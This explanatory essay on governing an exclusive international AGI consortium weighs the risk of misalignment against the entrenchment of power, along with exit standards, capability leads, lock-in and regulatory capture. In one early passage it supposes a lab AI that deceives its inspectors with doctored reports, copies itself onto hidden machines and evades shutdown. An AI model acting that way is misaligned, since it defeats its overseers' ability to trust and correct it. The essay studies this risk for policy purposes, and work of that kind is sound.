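# Entrenched power and misaligned AI: weighing two risks when ending an AGI consortium's monopoly

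## What an exclusive AGI consortium is, and why ending its monopoly is hard

An exclusive AGI consortium is a proposed international body with the sole right to develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. The member states would ban everyone else from frontier development because nobody yet knows how to guarantee alignment, which means that a very capable AI system pursues the aims its developers intended.

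The main argument for such a monopoly is that it gives the developer more time. Developers who race each other have a reason to cut corners on safety, whereas a developer without rivals can slow down or stop. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists less racing and more time to manage misalignment among the benefits. It says that even being able to pause for a few months could be very valuable. It also lists the concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks. A decision about when to end the monopoly, and on what evidence, has to consider both the benefits and the drawbacks.

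No consortium of this kind exists as of December 2026. A few competing companies build frontier AI, mostly in the United States. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the US controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity. Government involvement is growing. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a 2026 executive order that envisages giving the US government a "voluntary" preview of top models before anyone else, and an export control directive that showed how much control Washington can exert over a lab. Multinational development has only been proposed, and not every proposal calls for a monopoly. Uppsala University (2026) proposes that mid-sized economies build frontier models together, and the plan in Axios' *First look* (2026) would have several companies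 in several countries scale up slowly under a verified US-China deal.

### The MAGIC proposal

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the version of the idea that later authors have built on. Its consortium would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

A consortium can stay exclusive by limiting the computing power that others use for training. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised chips, which, unlike algorithms and data, are physical objects that inspectors can find and count. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose a global ban on training runs outside MAGIC that use more than 10^24 floating point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in a run. Member states would require cloud-computing companies to block larger runs on their territory and would verify one another's enforcement.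 They would also impose export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment against states that stayed out or broke the rules.

The 10^24 threshold reflects the models of 2023. The 2026 "Intelsat for AGI" proposal, a time-limited arrangement, sets its threshold a thousand times higher. The direction in which the threshold is expected to move matters more than the figure. Better algorithms extract more capability from the same computing power, so MAGIC would lower its threshold over time. The limit on outsiders' capabilities is thus designed not to rise, while the consortium would slowly build more capable systems if its safety work succeeded.

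That safety work would start with models no stronger than existing ones, built to be "provably safe". Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme, with background checks, the threat of prison for leaks, and systems cut off from the internet. Non-compete clauses would keep scientists who left MAGIC from joining similar projects.

The collective feature is mainly about sharing benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first products to be scientific results from narrow AI systems, such as medical breakthroughs, which can be shared with another country at almost no cost. Later, general-purpose systems could automate a large fraction of the work people now do, and the member states would need to divide the proceeds fairly. Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify a mechanism for this. To reconcile wide membership with secrecy, they suggest that many states take part in the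 moratorium and few in the most advanced research. A typical member would then receive a share of what the consortium produces but see little of how it works, so it would have little evidence for checking a suspicion that something was wrong inside.

### A stop rule without an exit

The proposal has a rule for when safety research fails: "If it is not proven safe, MAGIC would stop building". MAGIC would then wait for new evidence and breakthroughs before resuming. This strict rule applies only to the consortium's own work and leaves the ban on everyone else in place. Success would not end the ban either, because a consortium that has proved its systems safe moves on to more capable ones. Read literally, the proposal contains no outcome after which others may develop frontier AI again.

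Hausenloy and colleagues set no end date and no exit standard (the evidence or conditions required before exclusivity ends). They do not say who would judge a proof of safety, and they give no voting rule or procedure for member states that believe the consortium, or a group within it, is abusing its position. They do acknowledge that safety research may be slow, that a single centre may innovate less than many, and that open recruitment is hard to reconcile with secrecy. The omissions are understandable in a short paper that offers "one positive vision" and openly sets aside politics and enforcement. A treaty could supply the missing exit terms, but drafters who start from this design would have to write them from scratch.

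*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a follow-up written for that year's AI safety summit in Britain, adds detail, some of which makes the problem worse. MAGIC itself would set and update the moratorium threshold, so the body that benefits from the ban would decide how far it reaches. Development of powerful systems could go ahead once MAGIC's researchers and world leaders had "compelling affirmative evidence" that they could do it safely. Involving world leaders is at least an outside check, but Miotti does not spell out their role or define "compelling". He lists what a company might have to show under a related licensing scheme, for example that its system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that bypassing its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. He concedes that these are only illustrations, since AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". The plan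 also includes an emergency "kill switch", but it is meant for dangerous AI, and MAGIC would maintain it.

Some later plans address one gap or the other. *A Narrow Path*, the 2024 plan from Miotti's campaign group ControlAI, calls for 20 years without superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, though this period applies to building such systems rather than to a monopoly. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, a 2026 proposal that draws on MAGIC, gives states a way to check the international body if it becomes tyrannical.

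The neglect of how an agreement would end goes well beyond MAGIC. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that work on such agreements has naturally concentrated on the restrictions and paid little attention to ending them. He searched a set of nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties for precedents and found none with specific criteria for voiding the whole agreement. Their exit provisions mostly cover the withdrawal of a single dissatisfied state.

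### Two dangers

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, in the worst case by taking control from people. Suppose the consortium trains a system to run its laboratories and rewards it whenever inspectors approve the results. The system may come to aim at approval rather than good research, and the two would look exactly the same in testing. Later the consortium puts it in charge of data centres and budgets. Inspectors who might withhold approval are now an obstacle, so the system gives them doctored reports and copies itself onto machines they do not know about. By the time they notice, they can no longer shut it down. The system could do all this without hating people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) explains that power and resources are useful for a very wide range of goals, so a capable system with almost any unintended goal could end up seeking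 them.

Power entrenchment means that the consortium, or a group within it, gains dominance that nobody else can reverse. The AI does what it is told, and the danger comes from the people instructing it. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, offers a fictional example. A company called Apex AI pulls ahead of its rivals, and the US government, afraid of China, merges all American AI development under a secret Oversight Council. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the Apex executives' AI systems draft most proposals and filter what the other members read, so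 the executives have no need to seize the council outright, although they could.

The Apex story concerns only one country. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that autocracy is less likely when several governments have real control over a project, because the rest can resist if one turns authoritarian. That is a fair point in favour of a consortium over a national project, but it depends on the governments being able to see what is going on, and the loss of that ability is central to the Apex story. A consortium would also start with fewer rivals than Apex had, since its members would have outlawed them.

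*Misalignment or misuse?* presents the two dangers as a dilemma in which a misaligned AGI may disempower humanity and an aligned one gives the few people who control it unparalleled power. An AI system that its owners cannot trust is a poor tool for dominating others. Once they can trust it, the reason for the monopoly disappears just as the monopoly becomes most useful to whoever holds it, which complicates any rule for ending it.

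### Two ways to get the date wrong

Premature opening means ending exclusivity while alignment is still unsolved. Companies and states then resume the race with systems they cannot control, one of which may escape control permanently. Prolonged exclusivity means keeping the monopoly after it starts to add more danger than it prevents.

Under these definitions, opening and staying closed can both be errors at the same time. Suppose alignment is nearly solved, and a faction inside the consortium is close to taking it over. Opening now would be premature because some risk of misalignment remains, but staying closed would be prolonged exclusivity because the faction is by now the greater threat. The states can then only pick the smaller danger.

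If the quality of the evidence stays the same, a stricter exit standard makes premature opening less likely and prolonged exclusivity more likely. In an invented example, a panel reviews the evidence once a year, and each review is independent. Each review has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting that alignment is solved while it is still unsolved, and an 80% chance of recognising a solution once researchers have found one.

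| Exit standard | Chance of premature opening during five years of unsolved alignment | Average wait after a real solution |
|---|---|---|
| One favourable review | 41% | 1.25 years |
| Three favourable reviews in a row | 0.3% | 4.8 years |

The stricter rule removes nearly all the risk of opening too early, but it extends the monopoly by three and a half years, at a time when only the consortium has the world's most reliable systems. A panel that misses a subtle form of deception one year will probably miss it the next, so three reviews give less protection than the figures in the table imply, but they still cause the full delay.

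Spending money on better tests can reduce both the chance of premature opening and the average wait, which no choice of standard can do. If the panel erred in only 2% of reviews before a solution existed and recognised a real solution 95% of the time, requiring a single favourable review would cut the chance of premature opening to about 10% and the average wait to just over a year.

Real panels would also work under pressure. Finke expects companies with a stake in frontier AI to try hard to satisfy whatever condition the treaty names, whether or not the danger behind it has passed. He also expects that somebody may spend resources to keep the limits in force after safe development has become possible. If a consortium holds the monopoly, it is the obvious candidate to do this.

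### Why waiting is not neutral

Waiting until it is safe sounds like the cautious default, and in ordinary regulation it often is. If a medicines agency delays approving a new drug, patients may lose a year of treatment, but the agency can still approve the drug the next year. The delay doesn't make the agency more powerful or the drug company less able to make the drug.

An exclusive consortium's monopoly can become harder to end while states wait. Outsiders are short of chips and held under a compute ceiling that falls as algorithms improve, while the people who know how to build frontier systems are bound by non-compete clauses. The consortium keeps the best models and may go on improving them. If a treaty lifted the ban after ten years, there could be few organisations able to take advantage of it. The consortium might also be strong enough to refuse. 80,000 Hours expects extreme concentrations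 of power to reinforce themselves, because those who hold power would probably use their advantage in AI to keep it. Forethought makes the related point that if the first project to build AGI gains a large enough lead, it can choose whether to hand power back.

Opening too early may be just as irreversible. States cannot recall a model once copies of it have spread, and an AI system that has taken control from people will not give it up because a treaty body reverses its decision. But an early opening might do little harm and leave time to restore the ban, and a long monopoly might end with an orderly handover. Because either error could be permanent, neither keeping the monopoly nor ending it is the safe choice when in doubt.

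A rule that keeps the monopoly in place until AI is proven safe gives no weight to the risk of entrenchment. A sensible standard would compare how much another year of monopoly reduces the risk of misalignment with how much it increases the risk of entrenchment. The result depends heavily on whether alignment research is progressing. If it has stalled, waiting longer increases the risk of entrenchment without making AI safer. Proof may also never come, and Finke notes that many people in AI development think provably safe systems are out of reach. If they are right, the rule would make the monopoly permanent without anyone having voted for that.

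## How a lead in AI capability could become permanent dominance

A treaty that gives the consortium a monopoly for a few years would lead to permanent dominance only if four things happened in sequence: the ban removed the consortium's rivals, AI sped up the consortium's own research, its lead grew until it could dominate the world, and it then made that position stable. The treaty would remove the rivals by design, and measurements at a present-day company provide some evidence about the speed of research. The claims that a lead would turn into domination, and that domination would last, rest almost entirely on argument.

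### Who would be left to resist

Forethought makes the general argument in its note on AGI and world government. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide what aims to give it. The obvious solution is a written constitution, with the project's governing board settling unclear cases and approving changes. The board then controls how the project's AI systems behave and, through them, how later systems behave. If AI research also speeds up enough for the project to get quickly from AGI to superintelligence, the board might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very fast, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing a comparable system. The board would then be a de facto world government.

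In a note it describes as work in progress, Forethought takes seriously the possibility that a lead in AI capability could become permanent dominance. This becomes more likely the faster AI progress is, the longer it continues, and the less the leading project needs from third parties.

Whether a lead becomes permanent dominance also depends on the kind of organisation that holds it. A company is the least likely to achieve dominance, because its government has far more hard power, can monitor it and can take it over by force. A national project has no government above it, but other countries can threaten war or withhold essential chipmaking components until it gives them the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). Such threats work less well against a consortium of governments, because it has more hard power than a single country, it may include the whole semiconductor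 supply chain, and many of the states that might have opposed it are members.

Wide membership makes it harder for one government to hijack the project, but it also leaves fewer states outside that could oppose the project as a whole. If a faction took over a consortium that included nearly every major power, no strong outside coalition would be left to resist it.

Members would keep some leverage over the consortium. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson points out that no country could make advanced chips alone without a massive short-term loss of output, because essential steps take place in different countries. A member that hosts one of those steps, as the Netherlands does with the chip-equipment maker ASML, could halt deliveries if it no longer trusted the consortium. It would lose this leverage once the consortium learned to do without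 it, and better AI would make that happen sooner.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

A ban on rivals creates a large lead only if the consortium keeps advancing, and AI may let it advance much faster than people could alone. The best measurement so far comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and headcount. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's progress on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of a standard capabilities index, progress was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80%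 of the current speed-up.

The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR says the lower figure could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and messier work may be speeding up less. Readers cannot resolve these uncertainties themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

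Under exclusivity, states could not compare the consortium with other developers, since there would be none at the frontier. They would have to judge how fast it was advancing from its own data, and good access does not guarantee agreement about what such data mean. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July 2026 models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

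Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Her calculation goes as follows:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power that goes into training it, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. AI assistance mainly improves the algorithms. For capability as a whole to advance twice as fast, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
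2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). With compute held fixed, a pace 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour every month. Cotra's rough figure for the present is a tenfold gain. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

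On these assumptions, a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace of progress, because computing power for experiments is scarce. This bottleneck is serious, but it has not stopped the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too. Cotra adds that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of data from one company is weak evidence for that date, but it is enough to make a doubled pace a reasonable assumption for a treaty that would last several years.

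METR measured a company in a race, however. A consortium could deliberately go slower, as MAGIC's founders would want. It could also go faster than any company, because pooling its members' chips would ease the shortage that holds researchers back. The treaty would leave the choice of pace largely to the people running the consortium.

### Why lifting the ban may not restore competition

Suppose that a treaty freezes outsiders for five years while the consortium advances at twice the earlier pace. Let one unit be the progress that the whole field made in a year before the treaty. If everyone starts level, the consortium has made ten years of progress by the time the ban ends, and outsiders have made none. From then on, the gap depends on the two speeds:

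gap after *t* years = 10 + (consortium's pace − outsiders' pace) × *t*

If the consortium keeps to its doubled pace, the results are as follows.

| Outsiders' pace after the ban ends | Gap five years later | Time until they catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the pace before the treaty) | 15 years of progress | Never |
| 2 (the consortium's pace) | 10 years of progress | Never |
| 3 | 5 years of progress | 10 years |
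| 4 | None | 5 years |

Even if outsiders progress as fast as the consortium, they stay ten years behind. They can catch up only if they progress faster or the consortium shares its results. If it shared eight years' worth of research, the gap would immediately fall to two years.

The example shows the difference between legal opening, when the treaty stops forbidding others to develop frontier AI, and effective opening, when outsiders can also compete in practice. Legal opening comes after five years, but effective opening may never come. In that case, the danger of entrenchment would continue after the monopoly had formally ended, and a state that counted only the years of the ban would underestimate it.

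The lead a ban of fixed length gives the consortium depends heavily on how fast the consortium advances during the ban. At the two ends of METR's range, 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier pace, the gap after five years would be 5.5 or 14.5 years of progress. A cautious consortium that advanced at half the earlier pace would be 2.5 years ahead, and one that paused completely would have no lead in capability, though it might still hold most of the chips and the experienced staff.

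Latecomers often move faster than leaders, because copying is easier than inventing. Davidson cites Japan and China, which grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. The gap today is small. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download) was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in hacking and other security skills. AI companies also keep stronger models to themselves, so the full gap is wider than either figure. On Raschka's measure, which counts how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level, outsiders in the example would be five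 years behind, about twenty times as far as the best open-weight model.

Outsiders might not be able to close this gap as easily as today's followers keep up with the leaders. Today's followers can read some of the leaders' research, hire their former staff and train models on the outputs of the leaders' models (distillation). A secretive consortium that sold no access to its models would give outsiders little to copy. Outsiders would also resume research with AI assistants from five years earlier, just when AI was speeding up the consortium's work the most, so they might need help merely to match the consortium's pace.

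### When a lead becomes decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough for "complete world domination" a decisive strategic advantage. People disagree about how large that lead must be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements of the strongest view, including one from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argues that if AI rapidly improves itself, a lead of only months could be decisive, because it could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

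Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that such small leads are enough for dominance. If AI capability came in levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, and even a country with better AI would have to build the factories to make them. Additional computing power and data may also bring diminishing returns, which would make it harder to pull away than to catch up.

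Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this argument against a race between the United States and China. It is fairly reassuring there, because neither side is likely to get far enough ahead. It is much less reassuring about an exclusive consortium. If safety from domination comes from having rivals a level or two behind, a treaty that freezes the rivals removes that protection. The catch-up example describes the large, long-lasting lead that they consider hard to achieve in a race.

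According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Aschenbrenner expects that it would, partly through better sensors and missile defence, but he is speculating about weapons that do not exist. Until somebody builds them, a nuclear state could refuse the consortium's orders even if its own AI was ten years out of date. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, however, and a state that can deter an invasion may still be unable to compete economically.

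#### Theft, sabotage and attack

Outsiders could also try to destroy the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level cybersecurity scale on which only organizations at the top level can withstand the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. People generally place AI companies at level two or three. If a state stole the consortium's best model on the last day of the ban, it would immediately close the ten-year gap in the example.

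A stolen model would help less if the thief had few chips to run and improve it on. Export controls like those MAGIC proposes would keep chips scarce outside the consortium, and the nuclear-style security it proposes would make theft harder. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's essay, *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, adds that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems did all the sensitive research, because no human employee would know the secrets. This assumes the project can stop the AI systems from leaking secrets, which it could not count on while alignment remained unsolved.

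States that expect subjugation also have strong reasons to sabotage or bomb data centres. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that they could interfere early if they saw where the project was heading. This deterrent would probably weaken over time, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that as algorithms and chips improve, developers will eventually be able to advance without the large data centres that make good targets. Relying on the threat of attack is also dangerous. Forethought worries that excluded countries might launch strikes or take short-cuts on safety to prevent a world government, and it recommends giving them major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. If that worked, it would reduce the risk of war, but also the outside resistance that might have stopped entrenchment.

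Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object that AI gives people a decisive advantage only if they stay in control of it, and that very rapid progress makes them more likely to lose control. This higher risk of losing control makes entrenchment less likely only by making a misalignment catastrophe more likely.

#### Dominance through growth

A lead might become decisive without any fighting. Davidson asks whether a country could simply outgrow everyone else. Economies have historically grown at a roughly constant rate, so a country eight times as rich as another stays eight times as rich if both grow equally fast. AGI could change this by letting a country turn output directly into more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, which then produce more output. In Davidson's simple model the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy:

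*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Suppose one trading bloc starts with 60% of world output and the rest of the world together has 40%. By the time the bloc has grown tenfold, the rest of the world has grown only 2.5-fold, and the bloc's share has risen to 86%. When the bloc has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%.

The bloc has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output alone and more than half together with its allies, so a consortium with many members could meet this condition. The argument also depends on AGI accelerating growth significantly, which Davidson acknowledges most economists do not expect.

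His own main doubt is that the technology may spread. Companies abroad can reverse-engineer imported robots, and American AI companies would compete to sell their services to foreign factories, such as those in Germany, which would then build the next generation of robots there. Preventing this would take a large, well-coordinated government effort. He thinks an alliance might make that effort against authoritarian rivals, or a small group might after using AI to seize power.

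An exclusive consortium would already have much of the necessary coordination, because its members would operate export controls and no competing company could offer a foreign buyer a better deal. Davidson notes that a single AI seller might charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains from trade, whereas competition among sellers could leave most of the gains with buyers. The spread of technology is therefore a weaker reason to doubt that a consortium could become dominant than to doubt that a country with several AI companies could. It is still a serious objection if the consortium sells its services widely, as its promise to share benefits would suggest.

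The lead could still be temporary, since a leader that reaches the limits of technology stops growing while others catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources no one owns yet, especially solar energy in space. A bloc with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the solar system's energy and keep that share even after everyone else had the same technology.

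### Why such a position might last

Dominant regimes of the past all faced threats that they could not remove. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove most of them. Lock-in is a state of affairs that is stable for a very long time, with no realistic way to change it. The paper claims that AGI would make this feasible for at least millions of years and perhaps for trillions, but it does not claim that lock-in is likely.

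An institution must first preserve its values. A written constitution leaves gaps, and later generations argue about what its authors would have thought. An institution with AGI could instead store an artificial mind that understands its goals, and consult that mind about new cases. Copies protect the stored information from damage. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of error at a given point, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. The institution could keep copies around the world so that no local disaster destroyed them all.

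The institution must also carry out those values faithfully. Human officials have ambitions that may conflict with this duty, but an institution could test AI officials in thousands of simulated situations, reset them often to a version it trusts, and have other systems supervise the ones that have been running longest. If experience might have changed an official's values, a fresh copy of the original could judge the case.

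Finally, the institution must prevent disruption. With uncontested economic and military dominance, it could produce more loyal AI systems than there are people and use them to watch anyone who might build a rival force. The authors think one AI observer per person would be affordable in the long run. In 2022, renting enough chips to match a human brain, by some estimates, cost about $10 an hour. Watching one person all year would cost nearly $88,000 at that price, so universal surveillance depends on computing becoming much cheaper. The authors think far less surveillance would probably be enough.

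Several familiar causes of regime change would then lose their force:

- **Foreign intervention.** Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before Germany lost the war. An institution that governed the whole world would have no foreign enemies.
- **Ageing and death.** Successors often change course, and the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems would not need successors. This may matter less than it seems, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.
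- **New technology.** Agriculture favoured hierarchical societies, and printing helped to spread Protestantism. A dominant institution could stay ahead of any group that benefited from a new invention, or prevent the invention.
- **Rebellion.** Coups and revolutions often succeed because soldiers or police refuse to defend the regime. A loyal AI army would not refuse.

Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, gives a similar list of causes of change but thinks technology is least likely to remove competition between societies. A government with total control at home can still lose a war. He thinks a head start of a few months in AI that automates science could be equivalent to several centuries of technological progress and might end that competition, though he is far from confident in this reasoning. Whether a consortium would face such competition depends on whether strong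 states remain outside it, and an exclusive treaty is meant to leave no AI competitor of any size.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are least certain of their claim that AI systems would keep their values. An AI system must keep learning to be useful, and learning may change what it wants. To prevent this, the institution could forbid troublesome ideas or even halt technological progress, but some sources of drift might remain. The three also worry that hacking might do worldwide damage in a highly centralised world. Their argument about disruption starts from uncontested dominance, so it shows how a dominant institution could stay in power but not whether a consortium could become one.

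These doubts matter less for the decision about ending exclusivity than they would for a forecast about the next million years, because a consortium that could keep its position for fifty years would already have defeated any exit clause its members wrote. The authors also expect that stability could grow gradually. A dominant group might secure its position for a few decades, then use that time to secure it for a few centuries, without any moment when outsiders could see that the change had become irreversible.

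The group's AI systems would have to be aligned well enough to remain loyal, but this is easier than solving alignment for a world with open competition. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that human-level systems would be enough for lock-in, and that their owners could use slow, expensive safety methods because a dominant institution could stop anyone from running a less safe competitor. Companies in an open race would need methods that also worked on superhuman systems and were cheap enough for everyone to use. A consortium might therefore be able to entrench itself years before it could show that ending its monopoly was safe.

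## How the consortium could capture the bodies that oversee it

The treaty would need a body outside the consortium, such as an inspectorate, a panel of scientists or a council of member states, to judge whether alignment was solved and whether anyone inside was gathering too much power. Institutional capture happens when such a body comes to serve the organisation it oversees. This can happen without bribery, and the overseers may not notice it.

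### Why regulators come to serve the industries they regulate

The classic account of capture is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Because a state can coerce people, it can forbid newcomers to enter a market, which a company cannot do. Established companies often want this more than they want money. In one of Stigler's examples, American limits on oil imports cost consumers $5 billion a year. Refiners would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that they would have had to share it with every new company that started refining oil.

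Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, and the American regulators of his day granted it. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new airline onto the main routes since its creation in 1938. Trucking companies filed more than 5,000 applications a year for interstate licences, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling. An exclusive consortium's founding treaty would ban all competitors, so the consortium would only have to preserve the protection that these industries had to lobby for.

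Stigler probably went too far with "as a rule". A ProMarket essay on the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among its five core weaknesses, and his own data better fit the milder claim that railways influenced regulation alongside farmers and the ordinary public interest in roads. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways. The limits tended to be stricter where the railways had more short-distance business to lose, and looser where farmers owned many trucks or good roads could bear the weight. Together these three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks and a quarter for six-wheeled ones.

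Later work explains how an honest regulator can end up in a similar position. In Nolan McCarty's 2017 model, from *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*, a legislature decides whether to give an agency power over a firm. The firm knows what different policies would do, but the agency does not. The agency can learn only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself, so it depends heavily on the firm's willingness to make them.

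Regulators may also defer to the people they supervise. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim to investigate its supervision of banks. According to ProMarket, Beim reported that supervisors were less aggressive in finding problems and following up on them because they deferred too much to the banks. Prestige appears to have been part of the reason, and the supervisors did not seem to be after money.

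### One organisation to study

The consortium's overseers would have only one organisation to study, whereas a bank supervisor can compare dozens of banks, hire from any of them and read research by economists who have never worked at a bank. The consortium would hold the only frontier models, so overseers could test them only on its terms. It would also employ most of the people who know how to train and examine such models, and its own experiments would produce nearly all the evidence on whether the newest systems were aligned.

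The inspectorate would come to depend more on the consortium over time. In the first year it could recruit from the companies that the treaty had just stopped from doing frontier work, and these recruits would know which questions to ask. Five years later their knowledge would be out of date. The inspectorate could then hire people whom the consortium had trained, or ask the consortium for briefings. It would probably also use the consortium's models to read the consortium's safety reports, because there would be too many for people to read. Its staff, its tools and its idea of a good test would then all come from the consortium.

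Inspectors who wanted to work on frontier AI would also have a career reason to favor the consortium, because it would be their only potential employer. Such conflicts of interest cause problems even where there are several employers. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Britain's AI minister about Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain ARIA's chair, which Onwurah called "a clear conflict of interest".

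### An outside assessor at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best current example of an assessor that depends on the organisation it assesses. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the terms of the assessment in which METR estimated that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, although METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. METR saw scores and training records for unreleased models, but it neither requested nor received access to try the models itself.

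Anthropic could also redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to METR. It said the confidential details could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had kept the right to tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Even so, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

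Legislators have not obtained the full report so far either. Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for it on 27 November 2026. The company's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused a week later. She repeated the reason given to METR and accepted that the refusal "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to refuse to show it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the company. A subpoena might not work on a consortium, since states usually grant international organisations immunity from national legal process.

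METR also judged that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had understated the acceleration. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In Anthropic's defence, the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public statement was accurate, but only readers of both versions could see how much it left out.

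One case at one company cannot show that assessors are usually captured, and METR does not look captured. METR (2026) said in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. Heavy redaction is not the norm either. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and except where the report says otherwise, none of these companies withheld anything important to the report's conclusions.

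The case does show that a company can voluntarily let in a critical assessor and still leave everyone else unable to check the assessor's work. METR's dependence also goes beyond redactions. For its summary on the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could edit the text before METR signed off.

An overseer of the consortium would be in a weaker position than METR, which can compare companies and keep working with the others if one shuts it out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. An overseer with only one developer to examine could easily avoid holding equity in it but would find it very hard not to depend on it.

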